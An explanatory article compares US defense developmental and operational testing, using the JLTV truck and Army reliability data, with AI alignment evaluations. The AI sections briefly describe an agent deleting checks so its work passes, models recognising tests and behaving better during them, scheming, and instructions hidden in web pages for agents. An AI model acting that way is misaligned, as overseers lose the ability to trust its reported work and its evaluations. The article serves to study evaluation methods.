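# Developmental and Operational Testing as a Frame for AI Alignment Evaluations

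## What are developmental and operational testing?

Developmental and operational testing are the two main kinds of test that the United States Department of Defense runs on a new weapon before buying it in quantity. Engineers use developmental tests to find faults and to check a design against its specification. In later operational tests, independent testers give a finished system to ordinary troops and observe whether the troops can do their job with it under conditions close to combat.

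Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Before releasing a model, they run alignment evaluations, which test for signs that it will behave in ways nobody intended. They run these tests largely with their own staff and in invented situations. How much an evaluation can show depends on who runs it and how closely it resembles real use. Defense law ties these two factors together, but they can vary independently. For example, a developer may run a very realistic test of its own model.

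### The two kinds of test compared

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, gives working definitions of both terms in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and the government both conduct developmental testing, to get feedback on a system's design before initial production. The government conducts operational testing, to evaluate the system in realistic conditions before full-rate production.

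Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions", of a weapon or a key component, to determine whether it is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". The definition specifies the conditions and the users, but not who does the testing. Other parts of the section provide for independence. They place the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation outside the chain of officials who buy weapons, and give the director no responsibility for developmental testing. The director's office, DOT&E, is the Pentagon's operational test office.

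| | Developmental testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults, improve the design, check it against the specification | Judge whether troops can carry out missions with the system and keep it running |
| Tester | The contractor, the program office, government test centers | A military test agency independent of the program office, with DOT&E overseeing major weapons |
| Users | Engineers and test crews, sometimes soldiers | Ordinary units with the training they would have in the field |
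| Conditions | Controlled, often with one stress at a time | Whole missions against a mock enemy |
| Test article (the exact version and configuration under test) | Components, prototypes, early production units | Production units or close equivalents |
| Decision | Whether to change the design or begin low-rate production | Whether to begin full-rate production |

Operational tests are more realistic than developmental tests, but not always harsher. As the National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) explains, developmental testers may push a system to its limits to learn how it breaks. Operational testers mostly keep to typical use. The Army defines typical use in a usage profile, which lists the scenarios a system will encounter and how often each will occur. Many requirements are averages over this profile, so a fault that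 appears only in a rare scenario has little effect on the result.

The National Research Council also describes a statistical convention that favors the weapon. Evaluators commonly start from the hypothesis that the weapon meets its requirement, and fail it only if the data reject that hypothesis at a standard significance level. A short test produces few failures, so it seldom provides enough evidence to reject the hypothesis, and a weapon that doesn't meet its requirement may still pass.

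The line between the two kinds of testing is less sharp in practice than the table suggests. Operational testers assess early prototypes, sometimes with typical users, while the design can still change. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Test & Evaluation Management Guide*, the Army Test and Evaluation Command manages both kinds of test for the Army, and a separate branch handles most of the operational ones.

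### The master test plan and the two verdicts

A test and evaluation master plan covers both kinds of testing. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), it sets out the tests' objectives, methods, schedule, cost and known limitations, and each organization's responsibilities. It is also an agreement between the program manager, who has a budget and a deadline, and the testers. For weapons under its oversight, DOT&E must approve both this plan and the detailed plan for each operational test before testing starts. The instruction also allows the manufacturer's employees to take part only as far as they would support the system in real missions.

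Evaluators use the operational test to judge two main things, effectiveness and suitability. *Effectiveness* is whether a unit equipped with the system can accomplish its missions in the expected environment and against the expected enemy. *Suitability* is whether the unit can keep the system in service, which depends on reliability, maintenance, training, manuals and safety. A weapon can be effective but unsuitable. Where relevant, evaluators also consider whether the system and its crew would survive an attack.

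### One truck from prototype to production

The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV), an armored truck that replaces part of the military's Humvee fleet, went through the whole sequence. DOT&E approved its master plan in July 2012. In August the program hired three companies, Oshkosh, AM General and Lockheed Martin, to build 22 prototypes each.

The companies tested their own vehicles first. Lockheed Martin had driven a combined 160,000 test miles by the time it delivered its prototypes in 2013, according to Defense Media Network's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV) Prototypes Delivered and Ready for Testing*. The military's project manager was already confident that all three designs met the key requirements.

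**Government developmental tests.** The Army then spent 14 months testing performance, reliability and armor, mainly at proving grounds in Maryland and Arizona. Near the end, in November 2014, Army and Marine units took the prototypes through four-day scenarios at Fort Stewart, Georgia. The main reliability requirement was an average of 2,400 miles between failures serious enough to stop a mission. DOT&E reported 7,051 miles for the Oshkosh truck, 1,271 for Lockheed Martin's and 526 for AM General's. Crews of all three complained, in effect, that small rear windows and blind spots kept them from seeing enough around the vehicle. In August 2015 the Pentagon approved low-rate production and the Army chose Oshkosh.

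Developmental testing continued on two versions of the production truck, because the engine maker had discontinued the original engine. DOT&E's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV) Family of Vehicles (FoV)* reports that in the 2017 tests, the first version was driven more than 96,000 miles for reliability and the version with the new engine more than 24,000. Early analysis indicated that both were meeting the 2,400-mile requirement. However, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Army and Marine Corps Joint Light Tactical Vehicle* (2018) checked eight maintenance-related requirements against test data from August and September 2017 and found that the truck missed the minimum on some of them. The officials responsible for the requirements had decided in May 2017 to accept shortfalls rather than delay the program or raise its cost.

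The plan had changed by then. The Army wanted less testing than the original plan included, and the Pentagon let the program enter low-rate production without an approved update to the plan. Testers later narrowed the plan, partly because only one design remained and partly to save money by reusing developmental test results. The Inspector General judged the narrower plan adequate.

Before an operational test, officials decide whether the system is ready by reviewing earlier test results, unresolved technical risks, safety certifications and the entry criteria in the master plan. The program office reported in the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2018) that all critical testing needed before the operational test was complete. DOT&E had concerns about the test rather than the truck. The Army had named its test unit only in November 2017, three months before the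 start, which left little time to train and equip it, and the Navy had not committed a ship for the amphibious missions.

For the initial operational test, a Marine infantry battalion and a reconnaissance squadron of the 101st Airborne Division used the trucks in California from February to April 2018. A test team of more than 200 people collected the data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army, Marine Corps begin testing new Joint Light Tactical Vehicle*. The units fought four-day simulated battles, and the Army unit also ran a week-long security operation. The units succeeded in 17 of 24 missions. DOT&E attributed most of the failures to combat losses and only one to truck breakdowns.

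The verdicts followed in October 2018. Three of the four variants were operationally effective. The fourth, which carries anti-tank missiles, was not, because crews found reloading slow and difficult and the older Humvee did the job better. None of the four was operationally suitable. The trucks fell short of their reliability requirement, doors failed to open, and crews still had the blind spots that the prototype test had revealed four years earlier. Military mechanics could not maintain the vehicle without help from the manufacturer's representatives, because the training was ineffective and the manuals contained errors and left out steps. Driving the trucks on a proving ground would have revealed little about this last problem, which lay as much in the mechanics' preparation as in the truck itself.

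**The production decision.** A major weapon may not go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has sent its report, which need not be favorable, to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. *Corps, DoD Test Office Differ on Effectiveness of New JLTV* (Kreisher, 2019) reports that the Marine Corps was already beginning to field the truck in February 2019, when its program manager said that better training and some physical changes had made it suitable and effective. The Army had planned its full-rate decision for December 2018 and made it in May 2019. By then, according to DOT&E's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)*, the program had developed upgrades for some of the deficiencies and shown them to soldiers, who liked the larger rear windows and the new forward camera. The operational test led to changes in the truck but did not stop the purchase.

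### Why Congress created the operational test office

Before 1983 the Pentagon had no separate, senior official for operational testing. In the early 1970s, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard, who made "fly before you buy" one of his rules for acquiring weapons, created a director of test and evaluation. According to the Pentagon testing official Steven Hutchison, that director was responsible for all types of testing. The military services still ran their own acquisition programs, and members of both parties came to believe that the services were buying weapons without rigorous operational evaluation. Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*, credits the Congressional Military Reform Caucus with leading the response.

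Senator William Roth argued for an independent testing office at a Senate hearing in June 1983. Foelber and Hamm, in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, supported the reform but added that Congress must also be willing to cancel weapons that fail. The law that created the office dates from September 24, 1983. Its director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so bad news can reach them without going through the officials who want the weapon. But GAO found that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

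Popular accounts tie the law to particular failures. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), names the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun that did badly in tests. The Sergeant York at most partly explains the law, because the operational tests that led the Pentagon to cancel it in August 1985 took place after the law was passed.

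The Bradley, an armored infantry carrier, often appears in the same story, but the dispute over it led to a later law. In the mid-1980s the Army and its critics argued over whether to fire real weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition. In 1986 Congress required live-fire tests, a separate category that measures what happens to a vehicle and its crew when a weapon hits.

### Terms for AI systems

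The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational tests of weapons that contain AI. Alignment evaluations, however, mostly concern general-purpose systems that private companies build and release to the public.

A *model* is the trained program at the center of such a system. It takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces a response. An *agent* is a model joined to tools, memory and a control loop so that it can carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching files, writing code and running it. A *deployed system* is the version of a model that users interact with, together with the developer's standing instructions, safety filters, tools and permissions. Changing any of these parts changes the test article, as the new engine did for the truck.

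An *alignment failure* occurs when a system is capable of doing what its developers or legitimate users intended but does something else. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program until it passes its automatic checks. Deleting the checks when the agent could have repaired the program is an alignment failure, whereas being unable to find the bug is a lack of ability.

An *evaluation* is a set of tasks or situations with a method for scoring what an AI system does. Developers publish many of their evaluation results in a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities, risks and tests that they usually release with the model.

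In a typical alignment evaluation before release, the developer's staff place a nearly finished model in many invented situations, often with a second model playing the user. In some of these situations, deceiving people or evading oversight would help the model complete its task. People or other models then read the transcripts and score how often the tested model misbehaved.

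## How far do developmental tests overstate performance in the field?

Many weapons go through both developmental and operational tests, so analysts can compare two sets of results for the same system. The *test gap* is the difference between developmental results and either operational test results or performance in real use. For example, Oshkosh's prototypes of the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle far exceeded the reliability requirement, but the production trucks missed it in the operational test.

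One truck program can't show whether this is typical. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), an expert panel's study of why so many defense systems prove unreliable, includes a wider comparison.

### The comparison of 44 Army systems

The panel compared the reliability of 44 major Army systems in the two kinds of test, using results from 1995 to 2004. The systems came from a database that the Army Test and Evaluation Command had built, and each had to meet three conditions:

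- It had results from both developmental and operational testing.
- Both results used the same measure, some version of the mean time between failures.
- The two tests took place fairly close together, which limited how much the design could change in between.

For each system, the panel's chart shows the logarithm of the ratio of its reliability in developmental testing to its reliability in operational testing. The value is zero if the two reliabilities are equal and positive if the system was more reliable in the developmental test. The chart also marks whether the system met its requirement in both tests, in neither, or in only one.

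The panel concluded that developmental tests often overestimate reliability under realistic conditions. It described operational estimates as "considerably lower" than those from late developmental tests, but its text gives no average ratio. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the gap's direction than of its usual size.

The underlying analysis is also unpublished. According to *Summary of Findings and Recommendations From the National Research Council Report* (Fries, 2015), it came from Ernest Seglie, a retired official of the operational test office who advised the panel without pay.

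Some of the gap may come from how testers count failures. The National Research Council points out that the Pentagon does not require both kinds of test to use the same definitions of failure and scoring rules. Chance matters too. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman warn in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models* that a short test with few failures can leave little confidence in the result, so the ratio for any one system may be far off.

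Defense systems also had poor reliability in this period. Major systems met their reliability requirements in 41 percent of operational tests between 1985 and 1990, but in only 20 percent between 1996 and 2000. The Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008) reports that in the mid-to-late 1990s the military services generally stopped testing and fixing systems continually during development. The Army went further than the other services, essentially eliminating its military developmental testing staff and letting each program decide whether the government would run developmental tests at all. Programs with stronger developmental testing might have smaller gaps between developmental and operational results.

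### Why the results differ

The National Research Council named four likely causes of the gap and suggested a remedy for each.

| Feature of developmental tests | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| Highly trained operators replace typical users | Let ordinary units try the system, especially its software, and report problems |
| No enemy forces or countermeasures take part | Simulate the stresses they would cause, such as those of evasive maneuvers |
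| Events follow a script that operators often know | Stop telling operators the exact sequence in advance |
| Simulations stand in for some of the system's functions | Test the full system under realistic conditions before delivering it to the government |

The use of simulations may explain why faults in the connections between parts, or between systems, often appear first in operational tests.

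All four causes concern the conditions of the test rather than who runs it, so a developer could in principle remove much of the gap while keeping control of its own tests. But the tester and the conditions usually change together, so the 44 pairs of results can't show whether independent testers would have found more faults under identical conditions.

Later cases illustrate the same causes. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a yearly review of what operational tests uncover, describes a helmet display for pilots of the CV-22 Osprey. Developmental testers had tried the display in only a few environments. In bright sunlight and over brightly lit cities, it made pilots less aware of their surroundings. In another case, highly skilled operators detected test torpedoes effectively with a ship's sonar, but the sonar missed its performance targets when typical fleet operators used it.

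Tests can also overstate performance when the hardware tested differs from the hardware in the field. Earlier tests of a defensive system for the F/A-18 fighter used modified aircraft whose hardware differed from that of the operational fleet. Cabin pressure problems appeared only when testers installed the system on operational aircraft.

### How many problems are new?

DOT&E's reviews from the mid-2010s show how often operational tests revealed significant problems that nobody had known about before. This happened in 18 of 48 programs in fiscal 2014, 29 of 75 tests in fiscal 2015 and 30 of 83 tests in fiscal 2016, or between 36 and 39 percent each year. The reviews count problems instead of comparing reliability figures, so they can't be used to update the ratios for the 44 systems.

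Many of these problems could have been found without an operational test. Of the 49 new problems in fiscal 2016, DOT&E judged that developmental testers should have found 35, because those problems did not depend on realistic conditions. One was faulty logic that caused a missile to miss when its target used countermeasures. In fiscal 2014, the office judged that 16 of 27 new problems could have been found earlier. These are the office's own judgments, but they suggest that incomplete developmental testing accounts for more of the late discoveries than anything unique to operational testing.

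Program offices already knew about 130 of the 179 significant problems in the fiscal 2016 tests. Some had not finished installing a fix, while others had considered the problem too minor to delay the test. An operational test could still reveal how much a known fault mattered. For example, developmental tests of one Littoral Combat Ship variant had shown that a sensor used with the ship's main gun tracked poorly. DOT&E reported that in the operational test, the crew had to assign an extra person to the sensor and still fired excessive ammunition at a single target.

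### Correcting for the mix of conditions

A developmental test may include the right conditions in the wrong proportions. At the panel's workshop, the Army reliability analyst Paul Ellner proposed correcting for this by reweighting the results to match the usage profile. The calculation is a weighted average:

**field failure rate = sum over conditions of (share of use × failure rate in that condition)**

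Ellner gave the example of a vehicle that spends 10 percent of its test on rough ground but will spend 80 percent of its missions there. Suppose, for illustration, that it fails once per 1,000 km on smooth ground and five times per 1,000 km on rough ground.

- With the test's mix of ground, the rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 failures per 1,000 km.
- With the mix in real use, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 failures per 1,000 km.

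The vehicle hasn't changed, but it fails three times as often. Its average distance between failures drops from about 714 km to 238 km.

The correction is only as good as the data for each condition, and the reweighted estimate depends most on rough ground, which the test sampled least. If the test covered 10,000 km, only 1,000 km would be on rough ground, with about five failures. A 95 percent confidence interval based on five failures runs from about 1.6 to 11.7 per 1,000 km. Even if testers knew the smooth-ground rate exactly, the predicted field rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 9.5 per 1,000 km.

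Reweighting also requires separate results for each condition, but testers commonly report only a pooled figure. The National Research Council argued that this practice serves decision makers badly. Engineers who know that failures cluster on rough ground or in high temperatures can look for the cause. If they can't fix it, commanders can restrict the missions they use the system for.

Another option is to get the proportions right in the test itself. In what Ellner called "balanced" testing, the system undergoes about as much stress in each period of the test as it would in the same period of a real mission. AI developers do something similar when they replay real conversations with an unreleased model.

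### The turret that reweighting could not correct

Ellner also described a vehicle with a turret for which reweighting fell far short of closing the gap between developmental and operational test results. In the developmental test, the vehicle stood still and drew its power from the base, and the contractor's technicians operated it. Turret problems accounted for 8 percent of the vehicle's failure rate, which rose to 23.9 percent after analysts reweighted the results to match the usage profile.

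In the operational test, military personnel drove the vehicles and ran the turrets on vehicle power. The turret accounted for 60.4 percent of the failure rate.

These are shares of total failures, so they don't give the turret's failure rate per hour or per mile, only its failures relative to the rest of the vehicle. For every 100 failures elsewhere in the vehicle, the turret had about 9 in the developmental test, 31 after reweighting and 153 in the operational test. Reweighting moved the developmental figure toward the operational one but left most of the difference unexplained.

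Reweighting assumes that each condition produces the same failure rate in the test as in the field, and that the test included every condition that matters. The turret test included no driving, no vehicle power and no military operators, so analysts have no data from those conditions to reweight. If a fault appears only when the vehicle moves, a test on a parked vehicle will record a rate of zero for it, and reweighting can't raise that rate.

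The remaining difference therefore suggests that the turret had *failure modes*, or distinct ways of failing, that the developmental test never triggered. The ones it did trigger may also have become more frequent. Ellner said both effects generally contribute to the gap, but the turret figures can't separate them.

He therefore advised programs to aim above the required reliability in developmental testing, to allow for a later drop. But even a perfect developmental score would mean little if the test could not produce the failures that occur in use.

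Analysts can also estimate a new system's likely drop in performance from the past gaps between similar systems' developmental and operational results, and adjust its developmental results accordingly. This can account for failure modes that nobody has yet seen, provided the new system resembles the old ones. The National Research Council supported the approach but noted that designs change between tests, so the two results may describe somewhat different systems. *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (Krometis, Provost and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining developmental and operational data on the Army's Stryker armored vehicles. It found the methods promising, but stressed that defensible results depend on careful assumptions.

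### Why the panel wanted faults found early

Operational tests reveal faults that developmental tests miss, but the panel did not want programs to rely on them to find faults. By the time operational testing starts, engineers have largely settled the design. Changes are expensive and can create new problems where the altered part connects to others. Fries, who chaired the panel, summarized its view that operational testing comes too late for programs to deal with faults efficiently.

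Bad operational results don't usually stop a purchase either. DOT&E evaluated 52 systems for Congress between 2006 and 2011. Half missed their reliability thresholds and 30 percent were unsuitable, according to the National Research Council, but the Pentagon cancelled none of them. A fault that is still present at the operational test may well reach the troops.

The National Research Council panel expected contractors' own tests to produce most of the improvement in reliability. It recommended that contractors show with data that a prototype meets the operational reliability requirement before they deliver it. It also said that the government should test the full system under realistic conditions near the end of developmental testing, and that a system that falls short should go on to the operational test only with a justification. The panel also wanted each fix tested on the full system,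 since a report describing a planned fix doesn't show that it works.

In the late 2000s, the operational test office (DOT&E) set a goal that initial operational tests should confirm performance rather than reveal new failure modes. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes plans to combine developmental and operational testing and to build diagnostics into software, so that testers can find operational deficiencies sooner.

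The Defense Science Board concluded that no amount of testing would make up for a program's failure to plan for reliability from the beginning.

### What operational tests miss

An initial operational test usually lasts only a few months, while the system may stay in service for decades. The test is too short to reveal most problems from metal fatigue, aging or long exposure to weather. Testers can recover some of this information by measuring wear on parts that have not yet failed, such as vehicle treads or machine gun barrels. Developers can also run accelerated tests, which apply unusually high stress to make parts wear out sooner.

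Testers receive only a few vehicles or missiles, so the results partly reflect those particular units. If one is much worse than the others, it may have an occasional manufacturing fault that affects only part of the fleet. The test also covers a limited set of scenarios, mostly from the usage profile, and provides little evidence about other uses.

After the test, the manufacturer may change a supplier or a production method, so troops receive something slightly different from what was tested. The National Research Council recommended that outside experts review such changes for their effect on reliability.

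Troops may also use a system in ways no tester foresaw, causing failures that neither kind of test was likely to produce. The panel therefore wanted the services to collect reliability data on every system in the field and send it to the manufacturers. It also proposed a database of each system's reliability at successive stages of development, and ideally in the field, so that analysts could measure the test gap for different types of system.

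## How far does the distinction carry over to AI models?

The evidence on the test gap comes from trucks, turrets and missiles, and the Pentagon has been slow to extend its test procedures to the kind of AI that alignment evaluations usually concern. Its manual on operational tests of AI, as issued in December 2024, focuses on *supervised learning*, in which a program learns from labeled examples, such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck". The manual excludes *generative AI*, which produces text, images or code, until test procedures for it mature.

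Military staff already use generative AI. The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Security testing covers less than an operational test would.

### The defense terms, one by one

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Most parts of a defense test have some counterpart in tests of such a model, but some counterparts are closer than others.

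| Defense term | Closest counterpart for a frontier model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The company that trains the model | Good |
| Program office | The company's own managers, or a customer that buys access | Poor |
| Test article | The model with its instructions, filters, tools and memory | Good, but hard to hold fixed |
| Typical user | Anyone from a schoolchild to a professional programmer, and sometimes another program | Partial |
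| Adversary | People who try to misuse or manipulate the system | Good for outside attackers only |
| Usage profile | The mix of tasks and users in the company's records | Good for an existing product, weaker for a new one |
| Requirement | A written description of how the model should behave | Poor |
| Production decision | The decision to release the model | Partial |

**Program office.** A defense program office buys the weapon for the government and manages its schedule and budget. Under the manual, the program manager must also make sure that operational testers can see an AI model's training data and technical specifications. An AI company usually pays for its own model and decides when it is ready, so it acts as both contractor and program office, and no separate buyer has a duty to help the testers. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine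 Learning-Based Systems* (2024) describes many of AI researchers' test methods as inadequate for defense programs, where one organization develops the system and another tests it.

**Typical user and usage profile.** The Army could choose an ordinary battalion to test its truck, but no small group is typical of a frontier model's users. Even GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for general-purpose models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). However, an AI company can record how people use its current model, which gives it more detailed usage data than most weapons programs have. Those records are a weaker guide to the next model, because people may give a more capable system harder tasks and more freedom.

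**Adversary.** Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or file for an agent to read, much as an enemy might jam a radio. Alignment evaluations must also consider that the model itself may work against its testers, which a truck cannot do. A model may recognize a test and behave better during it. It may also engage in *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memo from the evaluation company Apollo Research, proposes both developmental and operational tests for scheming.

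Releasing a model resembles starting full-rate production, since any remaining faults reach large numbers of people. But the company makes the decision itself, and it can usually change or withdraw the model later at far less cost than recalling a fleet of trucks. This lower cost weakens the argument in defense testing for finding faults early, though some harms may occur before anyone notices the fault.

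Repairs are also less precise. Most AI models are *neural networks*, which compute their answers from very large numbers of learned values. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that engineers can't adjust these values to remove a particular fault, because they don't know where the network went wrong. They can retrain the model, but then they need to test it again to see whether anything else changed.

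### Separating the tester from the conditions

With AI, the tester and the conditions can change independently, which gives four combinations.

Outsiders can test a model under artificial conditions. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, for example, gave three companies' models the same invented questions under four different sets of instructions. Outsiders can also have real people test models, as in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put their own questions to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

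| | Artificial conditions | Real use, or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations of its own agents | A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a chatbot to different groups of its users and compares the results |
| **Outsiders test** | The comparison of three models by Vishwarupe and colleagues | Chatbot Arena |

The bottom-right cell, where a true operational test would belong, is the emptiest. Chatbot Arena fills it only in part. Its visitors ask real questions, but their conversations average 1.3 turns, and they vote on which answer they prefer. In an operational test of alignment, outsiders would observe typical users doing their ordinary work with the finished product, including its memory and tools, and record when the system departed from what users or developers intended.

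A review of published tests supports this view. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders examine 16 *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test tasks, and score how realistically each represented work, rules and oversight. Only τ-bench received full marks. It tests whether an agent follows a business's policies while serving customers, but the conversations are simulated. The review covered only benchmarks, so it would have missed private tests that outsiders run for AI companies.

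Filling all four cells would separate the effect of the tester from the effect of the conditions, which was not possible with the data on 44 Army systems. Comparing the two results in a row would show the effect of the conditions, and comparing the two in a column would show the effect of the tester.

Who runs a test probably matters even under identical conditions, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its system to answer them. The Department of Defense's manual therefore requires an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see.

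### Why a sharp division between phases fails

Aircraft traditionally went through the two kinds of testing in separate phases. A design that failed its developmental tests went back to the engineers, and one that passed moved on to operational tests. If it failed those, it went back to developmental testing.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), an expert committee's study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), found no clear distinction between developmental and operational testing for AI. The committee gave its reasons in the chapter "Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems." A deployed AI model is certain to encounter conditions missing from its training data. Engineers then collect data on those conditions, retrain the model, test it and deploy it again. Because this cycle continues for as long as the model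 is in service, the committee concluded that processes built around a clean division between the two phases fail for AI.

The finding is more about the order of the tests than their content. The committee still wanted operational testing under realistic conditions. It agreed with the operational test office that any substantive update to a mission-critical or safety-critical AI system needs its own operational test before fielding. It suggested a short "mini-OT" for this, perhaps in a simulation. It also held that the basic principles of systems engineering apply equally to AI.

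The Pentagon has kept separate guidance for each kind of test. The Department of Defense issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) two months after the operational testing manual took effect. Overlap between the phases also extends beyond AI. GAO has recommended that weapons programs in general test in repeated cycles, involve testers early and keep seeking users' views.

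The committee drew its evidence from briefings and case studies, and the commercial test tools it reviewed were mostly for image recognition. It had little experience with agents to draw on.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence current tests can justify when commanders use AI agents to plan operations or direct forces.

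The researchers screened 26 public documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO military organizations, and extracted 240 practices. A test activity counted as a practice only if its description showed what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. The researchers then identified each method's assumptions about the system under test, keeping only the eight that the descriptions stated or directly implied. Finally, they compared these eight with seven properties of agents, such as persistent memory and the ability to delegate work to other agents.

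| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behavior | They can sort possible behavior into classes and test a sample of each | Agents combine tools and steps in ways nobody listed in advance |
| Known inputs | They can specify the system's inputs when they design the test | Agents choose what to search for and read |
| Fixed connections | They know which tools and services the system will use | Agents may gain new tools or helper agents after deployment |
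| Repeatable behavior | Repeated trials are independent samples from a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system | Memory can change behavior while the software version stays the same |
| Stable objective | The goal used to judge behavior stays fixed | Agents set intermediate goals and change priorities |
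| Composability | Results for the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | One agent's unpredictable output becomes another's input |
| Supervisability | A human operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents may act too fast, or in too many places, for one person to follow |

One of the researchers' scenarios shows how the assumption of bounded behavior can fail. An agent proposes moving two military units. One is a maintenance unit changing support areas. The other protects the main force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before it attacks. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both moves in the same class and might test only the harmless one.

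In another scenario, which concerns the stable objective, an agent changes a command's priorities, either because new intelligence justifies it or because it has misread the commander's intent. The output can look the same in both cases, but only the misreading is an alignment failure. To tell the two cases apart, testers would need to know what information the agent used and why it acted.

Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions. A test program can then follow every required procedure and still give little reason to believe that the fielded system will behave as the tested one did.

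However, they inferred the problems from descriptions of test methods and of agents, without testing any agents, and public documents may omit classified or informal practice. They also interviewed a dozen experts chosen through personal contacts. The list identifies places where tests may mislead, but it can't show how often they do.

Some of these assumptions already don't fully hold for weapons, as the test of the parked turret showed, and agents make such problems worse. All eight assumptions concern the system and its conditions of use, so an independent tester would face the same difficulties as a developer.

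### A system with no single mission

A truck's mission is to carry people and cargo, but the same general-purpose model may write code, summarize reports and answer medical questions, so testers have no single mission to judge it against.

Testers can evaluate an AI model in one role at a time. Richard and colleagues suggest limiting each claim about a model to a defined role and context, an idea they borrow from automated driving. Companies in that field specify an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which a vehicle should work, and testers draw scenarios from it. A company could likewise test a coding agent on repairing programs, without claiming that the results apply to medical advice.

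This works less well where the domain is hard to describe. Richard and colleagues note that an enemy can change the conditions of a military operation in ways that weather and traffic don't. Similarly, users of a public chatbot invent their own tasks. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* calls for test data that is complete and representative of the target environment. That standard is hard to meet for a product that people use for almost anything.

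As with weapons, an average over the usage profile can hide rare failures. If a model misbehaves on half the tasks of a certain kind, and those tasks make up 0.1 percent of its use, they add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall failure rate. Testers should examine those tasks separately if the failures could do great harm.

### Requirements about values

The truck's reliability requirement was a single number, whereas a frontier model's specification partly describes values. It may require the model to be honest, avoid harm and respect users' wishes, and these aims can conflict. The National Academies committee, writing about AI in general, described knowing what requirements to test against as a persistent challenge.

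Defense testers also make judgments that they can't reduce to a single number, such as whether a truck is "effective". AI testers can make a broad value more testable by naming actions that would violate it. For example, a specification might forbid an agent from deleting the checks on its own work. Richard and colleagues describe software that enforces such rules by checking each proposed action before the agent carries it out.

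People can agree on how to score behavior that needs interpretation if they have clear definitions. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two coders score how well models clarified unclear requests, let users steer the work and helped them check answers. After an initial round, the coders discussed their disagreements, tightened the definitions and scored everything again. Where their agreement could be calculated, it then ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that two trained people can apply the same rules, but not that the rules capture what users value.

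AI models can do the scoring at much greater scale, but Richard and colleagues cite evidence that the models' scores can change when someone rewords the scoring instructions without changing their meaning. Testers therefore have to check the scoring model before relying on it.

### Test results that age

The Army changed its truck's engine during testing, and everyone involved knew about it. An AI system can change more often and less visibly.

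The simplest case is an update, in which a company retrains the model, rewrites its standing instructions or gives it a new tool. The Department of Defense's manual requires program managers to define in advance what will trigger new operational tests after fielding, and to monitor for changes in the design or the environment. The extent of retesting can then depend on the size of the change.

Memory is harder to manage, because it can change a system without an update. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that tracks ships for a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on both its observations and the inferences it drew from them, without marking which is which. Those inferences affect what the agent does next, but no rule requires a new test because the software version hasn't changed.

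The model itself could also keep learning during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts this with the usual practice, in which developers train a model, freeze its *weights* (the numerical values it has learned), and then evaluate and release it. The frozen model learns nothing permanent from its users.

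With *continual learning*, the weights would change as people used the model. The Oxford article imagines a coding assistant that refuses some requests because they might help an attacker, where many of the users who object are honest security professionals. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less often, including when the user is an attacker. The tests before release would then no longer describe the model in use. In January 2026, the article judged that continual learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale.

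The Oxford article treats memory as a smaller problem than learning, because a developer can delete a harmful document from memory but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Richard and colleagues still count an agent with new memories as a different test article. Both positions are reasonable. Tests of a frozen model remain evidence about that model, but users interact with the whole system, and its memory may change what it does.

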